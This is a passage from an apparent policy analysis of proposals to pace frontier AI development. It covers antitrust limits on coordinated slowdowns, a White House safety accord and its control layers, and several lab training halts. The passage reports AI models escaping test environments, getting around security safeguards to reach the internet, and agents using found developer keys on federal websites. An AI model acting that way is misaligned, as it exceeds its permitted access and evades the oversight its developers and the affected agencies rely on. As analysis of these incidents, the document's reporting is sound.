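3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, regardless of what its rivals did, and asked governments to require the same of those rivals. That step could also make halts easier to judge, because an evaluator working inside a lab would know the real reason for one. Officials would benefit only if the evaluator was free to tell them.

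In the essay, Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that outsiders confirm it. He writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress." Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) was blunter, calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

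His main request to the government concerns the second step. He writes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". By support he means an antitrust waiver, which would allow competitors to coordinate in ways that competition law might otherwise forbid.

### Who joined

The essay appeared over the weekend of 12 and 13 September. By the following Thursday, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. AI companies also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow down together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

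The value of this support is harder to judge. On 29 September OpenAI launched products, including a personal assistant, meant to make AI more persistent, capable and independent. The same day, Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Delaying a share sale has a cost, but it doesn't slow a training run. Basu also reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Companies that wanted to slow down together were still competing hard while they waited for an agreement.

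### How officials answered

Trump responded from Ireland on 13 September, soon after the essay appeared. He did not order a slowdown then or in the following weeks. David Sacks, who no longer held his White House post, told the companies to slow down but not to "form a cartel". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that a company worried about its own work could simply stop. Vice President Vance called the push for regulation a "Trojan horse", in line with the suspicion of incumbents he had expressed in Paris.

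Officials were more hostile to the waiver than to slowing down. Law360 reports that the administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, he doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules while seeking exemptions so they can agree on limits to development.

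Nobody in this exchange claimed the power to make a company keep training. Sacks and Kratsios both treated slowing down as a company's own decision, and Kratsios offered it as the solution. According to Basu, Trump promised on 29 September not to "stifle" the technology, but that promise was about the government's actions. On this evidence, he refused to order a slowdown and did not claim he could prevent one.

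The government can challenge a joint slowdown in court, because the Justice Department and the FTC can sue companies for colluding. Refusing an antitrust waiver preserves that option. The official position in September was therefore that labs could slow down whenever they liked, even at the same time, as long as they hadn't agreed with each other to do so.

### Why stopping alone is different

Whether Kratsios's answer is good enough depends on what the company is worried about. Imagine two equally advanced labs, A and B, each deciding whether to race or slow down. If only one slows, it loses customers and prestige worth 6 to the other, which gains 6. Each lab that slows also makes the world safer, and this is worth 2 to both of them. (The numbers are invented.)

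| | B races | B slows |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 8, B gets −4 |
| **A slows** | A gets −4, B gets 8 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 0 instead of −4 if B races, and 8 instead of 4 if B slows. B is in the same position, so both race and get 0, though each would get 4 if both slowed. In this prisoner's dilemma, telling A that it is free to slow down doesn't help, because A already knew that.

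Now suppose the main danger to A is its own model, which has been trying to get out of its test environment. Slowing down might be worth 7 to A instead of 2. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 0 by racing. If B slows, A gets 9 by slowing and 8 by racing. A should therefore slow down whatever B does, even without an agreement. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in looks like a decision of this kind.

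Kratsios was therefore right about a lab that fears its own model, but his answer doesn't address Amodei's fear about the speed of the whole field, which one lab can do little to change.

The table also shows why Sacks used the word "cartel". With "prices are higher" in place of "the world is safer", the same numbers fit companies that would all profit from competing less if they could trust one another. Companies in a real cartel also want an agreement and find it hard to keep. A safety pact differs from a cartel only if the public also gains, and the labs' preferences can't establish that.

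### What rivals may agree without a waiver

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between separate firms that restrain trade. Courts read this as a ban on only unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, including those to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing how much the agreement harms competition against how much it helps. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

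Slowing down alone breaks no part of section 1, because there is no agreement. The risk for other conduct varies a good deal.

| What the labs do | Likely position without a waiver |
|---|---|
| One lab slows down on its own | Lawful under section 1 |
| Several labs lobby together for a law that would slow everyone | Generally protected as petitioning the government |
| Labs share safety research and reports of incidents | Usually lawful; a registered research venture faces the rule of reason and pays only actual losses |
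| Labs agree on how to test models for dangerous behaviour | Usually defensible if each lab still decides what to release and when |
| Labs agree to cap training compute or delay their next models | Serious risk, because it resembles an agreement to limit output |

Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks the debate over a waiver has made the law look stricter than it is. His *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* describes several ways companies can already do safety work together, with different degrees of legal protection and official oversight. His argument is persuasive for the middle rows of the table but helps less with the last row, which Amodei cares about most.

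A safety motive would probably not protect an agreement among labs to slow down from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered the society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court rejected this defence, reasoning that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Labs that agreed to slow down because competition makes AI dangerous would be making much the same argument, so Amodei was right to think that he needed to ask the government.

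The government has challenged an alleged agreement to slow a technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay devices that reduce exhaust pollution, and the companies settled that year without a trial. That delay would have harmed the public, while Amodei wants one to protect it. Still, the case suggests that the government can treat slower innovation as a harm to competition even when prices stay the same.

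#### A waiver the president already has

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for AI safety, but the president already has a narrower tool. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 statute behind Biden's reporting duty, also allows "voluntary agreements" between competitors. The president must first find that a condition exists that may directly threaten the national defence. Officials then work out an agreement with the companies, and the attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the Covid pandemic.

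A slowdown would be an unusual use of a law designed to increase supply, and opponents would surely challenge it. Still, using the law this way would answer some of the officials' objections to a private deal, since the government would approve the terms and supervise the meetings. The finding would be the harder part, because Trump would have to declare that AI development at its current speed may threaten the country, when the aim of his policy is to win a race.

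#### The lawsuit

By 20 September, without waiting for officials to decide, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, under the Sherman Act. According to Stan, their complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic* alleges that the companies agreed to slow AI, and bases this on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's about needing a waiver and Altman's about not waiting for one.

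The evidence of an agreement seems thin. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can't proceed merely by alleging that companies behaved alike; they must allege facts that suggest an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is not the same as promising to follow it. Altman's remark could mean that OpenAI would coordinate without permission, or that it would slow down on its own, which is lawful. The consumers must also show that a slowdown harmed them.

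Even a weak suit could make labs more cautious about halting. Suppose one lab pauses training after an incident and says others should do the same, and a rival pauses the following week for its own reasons. A plaintiff could then cite both the similar behaviour and public statements encouraging it. The companies' lawyers might reasonably tell them to halt quietly, to halt at different times, or not to recommend that others halt. This would make it even harder for officials and the public to learn why a lab had stopped.

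### Moats and cartels

"Moat-digging" is the accusation that a slowdown would keep smaller companies out of the market. "Forming a cartel" is a different accusation, that a slowdown would let the companies already in the market stop competing so hard. Whether the first is true depends on who has to take part in the slowdown.

Suppose the leading labs are six months ahead of a smaller rival, and every lab normally improves by 12 units a year, so the gap is 6 units. If only the leaders agree to move at half speed for a year, they gain 6 units while the rival gains 12, and their lead disappears.

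If a rule makes everyone move at half speed, the gap stays at 6 units, but the rival needs a year to reach the leaders' current position, twice as long as before. The accusation is therefore weak when applied to the waiver that officials were refusing, and stronger when applied to an industry-wide limit that also binds smaller firms.

The cartel charge fits the waiver better. Labs spend heavily on chips and training because their rivals do. If they all agreed to spend less, each could keep more of its revenue without falling behind the others. A pact could make AI safer and the leading labs richer, and those labs would have an incentive to choose terms that favor their profits.

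Commentators on the right and the left distrusted Anthropic's motives. *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Lowe Doescher, 2026), published in the conservative Washington Examiner, argues that the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Karpf thinks that unrestrained competition between a few companies is likely to lead to the worst outcomes. But a company in the lead has the most to gain from freezing everyone's position, and Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow.

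They wanted different things, however. Karpf is mainly concerned with who should set the pace, and he objects to the industry policing itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concludes that people should stop entrusting Amodei with so much power. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington has what they consider real leadership. Antitrust is one of the few bodies of federal law that already binds the largest AI companies. Someone who wants more public control over them would lose more than they gained by giving it up for a private agreement, even if slowing down is a good idea.

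Ferguson complains that the companies wanted regulation and freedom from regulation at once, but the two requests can be consistent. A lab that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might accept either a law requiring it or a waiver permitting it, and would ask for both if it doubted that Congress would act soon. A useful test of sincerity is whether the company would accept limits written by the government, and Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators at other companies as well as his own, but at least one specialist reporter thought the draft bill that leaked from Anthropic in October was weak.

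#### The case for refusing and the case against

The administration's best argument combines the cartel problem with China. The half-speed calculation also applies if the follower is a Chinese lab. An American pact would not bind that lab, so a year at half speed could erase a six-month lead. An exemption would also be hard to police because officials would see the companies cutting back together but could not easily tell how much of the cut was for safety, particularly after the government had stopped collecting information about training runs. Even without an exemption, any company that really believed its next model was dangerous would remain free not to build it.

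Amodei claims that coordinated pacing could preserve America's lead. He wants to keep export controls on chips, which would slow Chinese developers, while seeking an agreement with China. This answers part of the objection, but it depends on the export controls remaining effective and on an agreement that no one had negotiated. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time he announced the companies' accord (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He did not rule out all cooperation, since the White House had just agreed during a state visit to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the hotline.

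The weakness in the administration's position is that it rejected both ways a government can get all the labs to slow down together: ordering it, or letting the labs agree to it. Critics on the left wanted an order and opposed an agreement. Officials instead recommended that a lab wanting to stop do so alone, which the labs' prisoner's dilemma makes unattractive. This policy is coherent if the field as a whole is moving at a safe speed. If it isn't, the freedom to stop alone does little to slow the field.

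### The accord of 29 September

Trump's own answer came on 29 September, when technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House. Basu describes it as a one-page pact, and Trump posted it online with a second page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Huang's presence is notable because a slowdown would reduce the need for the chips Nvidia sells.

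The companies accepted that a developer of frontier models should have four layers of control.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company's own controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls and monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems it finds |
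| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems get fixed |

They also promised to meet regularly to set standards and share good practice.

The first layer of the document, which Trump published himself, goes further than the June order in one respect. Besides how well a model can hack, it covers loss of control, specifically whether a model hacks when nobody has told it to, both during training and after release.

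The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Mascellino reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. The text says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense. For now, a company that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

The commitments in the president's "morally binding" accord could still become legally enforceable through state law. If Anthropic or OpenAI copied the accord's four layers into the safety framework it publishes under California's SB 53, one of the state laws the president had been trying to remove, the state could fine the company for not following them.

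#### What it has on stopping

None of the four layers specifies when a company should stop training or withhold a model. The companies promise to fix problems, and a halt might be the only quick way to fix a serious one. If the outside auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the board committee might reasonably suspend the training run until engineers had fixed the problem. The accord leaves that decision to the company, and the terms Mascellino describes do not forbid slowing down.

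The accord sets no limit that a company must not exceed, and in this respect it is weaker than the promises about intolerable risk that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI made in Seoul in May 2024. It does give more detail about who checks the controls.

A New York Times report that day gave a good example of the problem the upper layers are supposed to solve. As Basu recounts, OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The people in layers one and two had apparently done their job. A board committee that heard from them directly might have acted, but only if it was willing to overrule the executives.

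The companies' regular meetings raise the antitrust problem again. Trump encouraged rivals to discuss safety standards nine days after news of a lawsuit that accused most of them of colluding. Agreeing on how to test models would usually be lawful even without his encouragement, but his encouragement would not protect them if they discussed how fast anyone should train. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to support prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

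#### How people read it

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu reads this as treating the matter as finished. Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised "tremendous self-policing". *AISN #83*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), describes the accord's contents as voluntary commitments to safety practices.

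The administration can fairly claim that it got an agreement from companies that disagreed about slowing down. The accord came less than three weeks after Amodei's essay, whereas Congress had spent more than a year failing to settle on any federal rule for frontier models. Illinois law also requires outside audits, and several bills in Congress proposed them. But the companies agreed easily partly because the accord asked for nothing that divided them, including any limit on their speed.

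### A new name and a new force

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). The order makes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", the federal government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). Trump also asked Congress to put the new term into law.

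The order changes what agencies call AI without changing what developers may do, but it could make some rules harder to write. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds people at almost everything, and some of them want governments to delay or forbid it. In federal usage, the term now also covers mail-sorting software. A bill to restrict what researchers call superintelligence would need a different term, or it would appear to restrict all AI.

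On 19 September, Trump posted about an "AI Force". On 4 October, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). This was evidently the AI Force under a new name.

Choosing an intelligence chief as leader continues a pattern from the June order, which put the NSA in charge of deciding which models need review. Such a leader is likely to see AI first as something adversaries might steal or use. The other two named members leaned in different directions in the spring, when Mythos Preview alarmed Bessent but members of Vance's staff sided with the June order's opponents. A lab that halted over a stolen model or a break-in would clearly find people in this group willing to listen. A lab that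 asked to slow the whole field would have to persuade Vance that it was not an incumbent protecting itself.

### From a waiver to a law

By November Amodei was emphasizing legislation more, and he proposed a federal law with five elements. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and would regulate the pace of frontier development as a whole. Anthropic had already begun working with embedded evaluators, and he said it had taken first steps towards adopting the other elements voluntarily.

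A statutory speed limit would avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that each obey a federal law haven't made an agreement with one another. It would also answer Karpf's objection to an industry that polices itself, because Congress would write the terms. It would not answer the objection about China, and it would strengthen the one about moats if it applied to small developers. Officials who had told the labs to slow down by themselves would have to decide whether they objected only to collusion or to any slowdown. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI set such limits.

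## How the policy would read a company's halt

Between August and November 2026, OpenAI stopped some of its training twice and Anthropic postponed a training run. These halts affected models still in development, whereas Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview in April applied to a finished model. Officials said little in public about any of the three halts, so how they would interpret a longer one has to be partly inferred from what they have said and done in similar cases.

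### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a developer rewards a model for good results. The company announced the pause only after it had ended, so the public had no chance to react while it lasted.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety framework. OpenAI had said on 7 August that it "cannot rule out" this, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). As Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, the framework committed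 the company to pausing development at that level. The pause therefore partly fulfilled a commitment that OpenAI had made before it had a model the commitment applied to.

The pause was narrow. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks, but smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Right after the break-in, the company had also stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then let these jobs resume one at a time.

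OpenAI also made short halts part of its routine. Its monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. Officials are unlikely to hear about most of these pauses, let alone object to them.

The announcement contains no request to the government, but at a briefing for reporters, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools for "coordinating this sort of pacing across labs and across countries". In July, Michael Kratsios received a briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Forlini quotes no official on the pause itself, and neither does Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*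 (2026).

### OpenAI's pause in September

OpenAI's second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI paused because an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access.

This pause was shorter than the August one but broader. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and stopped running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers kept working, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI also decided to abandon the training run in which the model had escaped and start a new one, so it probably lost more than eleven days of work.

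The public learned of the pause on 25 September, five days after it began. Hours earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions on federal websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of these incidents. In one, agents found developer keys and used them to get data from the Department of Education, all of which was public. In the other, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted it elsewhere online.

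OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again in future. Condon mentions no request to the government. The SEC and the Department of Education responded only to say that the agents had not harmed their data or systems.

Trump told reporters that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said "they" wanted to stop American progress because the country was leading China "by a lot". He was speaking after a meeting with Xi Jinping, China's president, and Condon does not present the remark as a reply to OpenAI. The remark is evidence of how Trump feels about a national slowdown, but only indirect evidence of how he would feel about one company's pause.

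### Anthropic's delay in November

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

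The delay did not affect Anthropic's current models. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to safety work. According to Lotz, Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making later models more capable.

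Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic made a large request when it announced its halt. In the same essay, Amodei proposed a federal law to regulate the pace of frontier development. He wanted it to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas. Lotz's article, published on the day of the announcement, quotes no officials.

In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, as Axios noted. A sceptical official could ask what had changed by November if nothing had gone wrong. Amodei answers that the next generation of models needs a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time.

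### Three of the four readings

An official who supports the dominance policy could see a halt as a private business decision, an attempt at regulatory capture, a justified security measure or a move that helps China. These readings can overlap, since a company might have a real security problem and also hope for favourable rules.

#### A private business decision

The strongest support for this reading comes from what officials have said. In September, Kratsios and David Sacks both told worried companies that they could slow down on their own. An official who agrees has no reason to respond to a halt, whatever the company's motive.

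A company's motive for halting could be commercial. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was short of computing power when Altman talked to staff about a joint pause with rivals. The company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, and pausing training could free chips for existing customers. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without the August pause.

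The chip shortage does not explain OpenAI's conduct very well, however. Its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it covers. A company pausing mainly to save computing power would be unlikely to add that monitoring.

#### A bid for regulatory capture

In Paris, Vance was suspicious of incumbents that ask for safety rules, so what a company asks for alongside a halt matters more here than the halt itself. By that test, OpenAI's August pause doesn't fit his suspicion well.

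OpenAI did ask for rules later, in its October paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which urges governments to make developers secure their systems. It would put the same duty on companies that host models, businesses that build products on them, and users. Many of these are small firms, for which compliance costs more relative to revenue. The paper also calls for "collective action among frontier labs" on pacing. An official who distrusted OpenAI could connect these requests with its two pauses, though the break-ins are a simpler explanation for both.

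Anthropic's delay fits better, because Amodei announced it in an essay about legislation. He wrote that Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which it adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy it. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. By his account, Anthropic's voluntary measures are partly meant to change what its rivals do, although they don't bind those rivals as a law would.

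Amodei's wish to let states go further counts against this reading, because it would expose Anthropic to more regulation by more governments. Large companies usually prefer one national rulebook, as OpenAI and Google did in 2025. Anthropic might expect its rivals to suffer more, but that explanation is rather elaborate.

#### A justified security measure

The best evidence for this reading is that the government got both OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict models in June 2026. Officials who asked for those restrictions can hardly maintain that holding back a model is always wrong. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* describes a shift to "AI interventionism".

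In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA advised labs to be ready to shut down a model that acts outside its instructions. OpenAI's two pauses came before this advice but fit it well. Federal policy supports some of Anthropic's reasons more than others. Vance had promised in Paris to protect American AI from theft, so officials would probably welcome time spent securing weights. They have shown less interest in delaying a model to improve its alignment when nothing has gone wrong.

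### A gift to China, and what the figures show

The evidence for the remaining reading comes from Trump and Sacks. Trump gave the lead over China as his reason for putting off the order on frontier models in May 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). In June, when the government restricted access to American models, Sacks wrote that the way to win the race was to be "pro-innovation" and that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril", as quoted in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Sacks was criticising government restrictions, so applying his complaint to a company's own halt is an inference, but an easy one, because a delay loses the same number of days whoever orders it.

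How much a halt helps China depends on how far behind it is. Amodei puts the lead at "rarely more than 6-12 months" in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). On 3 December, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated in October that models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind. Labs also have unreleased models, so the lead in development may differ from the lead among products.

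The country does not necessarily lose a day of its lead for every day that one lab stops. Suppose the leading lab is $m$ weeks ahead of the next American lab and halts for $h$ weeks, while everyone else carries on at the same speed. If $h$ is larger than $m$, the second lab takes over as leader, and the country's lead shrinks only by the gap between the two:

$$\text{lead lost} = \min(h, m)$$

Using Raschka's figure of three months, the national lead is 13 weeks before Anthropic's six-week delay. If another American lab is two weeks behind Anthropic, the lead falls to 11 weeks. If the nearest American rival is more than six weeks behind, it falls to seven. This assumes that Anthropic is the leader and loses the full six weeks, which may overstate the loss because its staff kept working. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the true loss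 could be anywhere in this range.

#### When delay protects the lead

Some halts could also preserve the lead. If Chinese spies stole the leading model's weights, they could wipe out most of it at once. Suppose a delay costs the country $c$ weeks, theft would cost the whole lead of $L$ weeks, and the extra security lowers the chance of theft by $p$. The delay is then worthwhile on these grounds alone if

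$$p > \frac{c}{L}$$

If the country's lead is 13 weeks and the delay shortens it by six, the extra security would have to lower the chance of theft by 46 percentage points, which is a lot to expect. With a lead of 28 weeks, about Epoch AI's estimate for hacking, the required reduction is 21 points. If the delay shortens that 28-week lead by only two weeks because another American lab is close behind, the required reduction is 7 points.

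A large lead therefore makes security more valuable and delay less damaging. Trump's claim that the United States is leading China "by a lot" supports tolerating a six-week halt more than opposing one.

#### Computing capacity

America's advantage in computing is larger than its advantage in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Sixty days of work at Colossus 2's full capacity would take the Chinese site about 857 days.

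That comparison covers only two sites, so it is weak evidence about national totals. Chinese developers can combine several data centres or find more efficient methods. They were evidently making up for some of the difference, since public models were only three months apart even though the top sites differed by about 14 to 1. An official could reasonably conclude that China would struggle to outbuild America during a short halt, but not that China couldn't catch up.

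On these figures, the argument that a halt is a gift to China is weak for an eleven-day pause or a six-week delay at one lab with close American rivals. It is stronger if the lab that halts is far ahead, the halt lasts for months, or the other American labs stop too.

### The features that would decide

The table compares the three halts on the features most likely to affect how officials interpret one.

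| Feature | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone or coordinated | Alone | Alone, though Altman had discussed a joint pause | Alone, with a call for limits on everyone |
| Incident or precaution | Both | Incident | Precaution |
| Training or release | Some training; slower release of Astra | Training and evaluation | Start of pretraining |
| Current products | Continued | Continued | Continued |
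| Request to government | None in the announcement | None reported | A federal law |

Whether the company acts alone probably matters most, because officials have already distinguished a lab that slows down by itself from labs that agree to slow down together. A joint halt would also look more damaging to officials concerned about competition with China, because no American rival would be left to take over the lead.

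An incident gives officials something to check. The SEC could establish from its own records that OpenAI's agents had taken nothing secret. A precaution like Anthropic's leaves no such evidence, so officials have to rely on the company's explanation, and those who already suspect Anthropic of regulatory capture are unlikely to trust it.

Officials have been more comfortable with delays to release than with halts in training. A delayed release leaves them a finished model to examine and use. Neither OpenAI's September pause nor Anthropic's delay gave them one.

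None of the three halts is known to have taken a working model away from a federal agency. This may be one reason why officials said so little. (That is a guess, and it is also possible that officials objected in private.)

The condition for ending a halt could also matter. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing is less about a fixed delay than about labs giving themselves "enough time" to reach a reasonable safety standard, according to Axios. A government tester could check a specific standard, such as whether the model still escapes from a certain kind of test environment. OpenAI's condition in September was that it should be "confident", which left the decision to the company.

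### One 60-day halt in four variants

Suppose a leading American lab halts for 60 days while it is one month ahead of its nearest American rival and three months ahead of the best Chinese model. The official responses below are inferences from the record since January 2025.

In the simplest case, one of the lab's models breaks out of a test and gets into another company's servers. The lab stops training the model's successor, tells CAISI what happened and asks for nothing. Officials would probably regard this as a justified security measure, because their own October advice covers it. Because the American rival takes over, the national lead shrinks only from three months to two. Sacks might regret the lost time, but he has told companies they may slow down.

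The lab could also halt without an incident. It might announce that its next model needs better safeguards than it has, delay pretraining for 60 days and publish a draft law on the same day. The delay would reduce the lead just as much, but officials would have much less reason to believe the company. Kratsios's answer would still apply, so officials would probably leave the lab alone and oppose its bill. Vance would have good reason to ask again whom the rules would benefit.

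The length of the halt should count in the lab's favour. A 60-day delay would cost a purely selfish company about $1.07 billion, on the figures used earlier. The company would accept that cost only if the delay made favourable rules at least 33 percentage points more likely, compared with 8 points for a two-week delay.

The response could be very different if the lab found the danger in a model it already sold. Suppose the military and several civilian agencies use the model, and the lab switches it off for 60 days. This might not slow training at all, but the agencies would lose a tool they depend on, even if security officials agreed that the model was dangerous. The lab could reduce the disruption by offering the agencies an older model or letting them keep the withdrawn one under supervision. If it refused to do either, officials would have a reason to punish it that has nothing to do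 with China or regulatory capture.

In the last variant, the lab and its two closest rivals agree to stop training for the same 60 days. The US lead over China falls by the full two months, to one month, unless another American lab is close behind these three. For hacking, where the gap is six to seven months, more than four months would remain. Officials could describe the agreement as both a cartel and a gift to China, and the Justice Department could sue. The risk that worried the labs might be the same as in the first variant, and three labs stopping would reduce it more than one lab stopping. Under the policy as officials explained it in September, they would resist this halt more than the others, though it would slow the field the most.

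Officials would disagree about how to respond to any of these, just as Bessent and Sacks disagreed about Mythos Preview in the spring. The response might depend as much on who had the most influence with the president that week as on the facts of the halt.

### What the government could do to a company that halts

An official who disliked a halt could try to make it expensive for the company or force the company to resume. The government has several ways to make a halt expensive, but its power to force a company to resume is doubtful. The analysis of that power below is inferred from the wording of statutes, since none of the three halts led to a legal order.

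#### Contracts

The government can decline to renew a contract with a company that halts. If the company fails to deliver something it promised, the government can usually end the contract and claim the extra cost of buying a substitute. Delaying a future model would breach a contract only if the company had promised to deliver that model. Withdrawing a current model might be a breach, particularly if the contract followed the 2025 purchasing memo's advice on keeping systems available.

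A leading lab has little money directly at stake. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic was earning $65 billion a year in August 2026, so $200 million is a little more than one day of its revenue. Losing the contract would not make the company restart a training run it thought was dangerous.

#### The supply-chain designation

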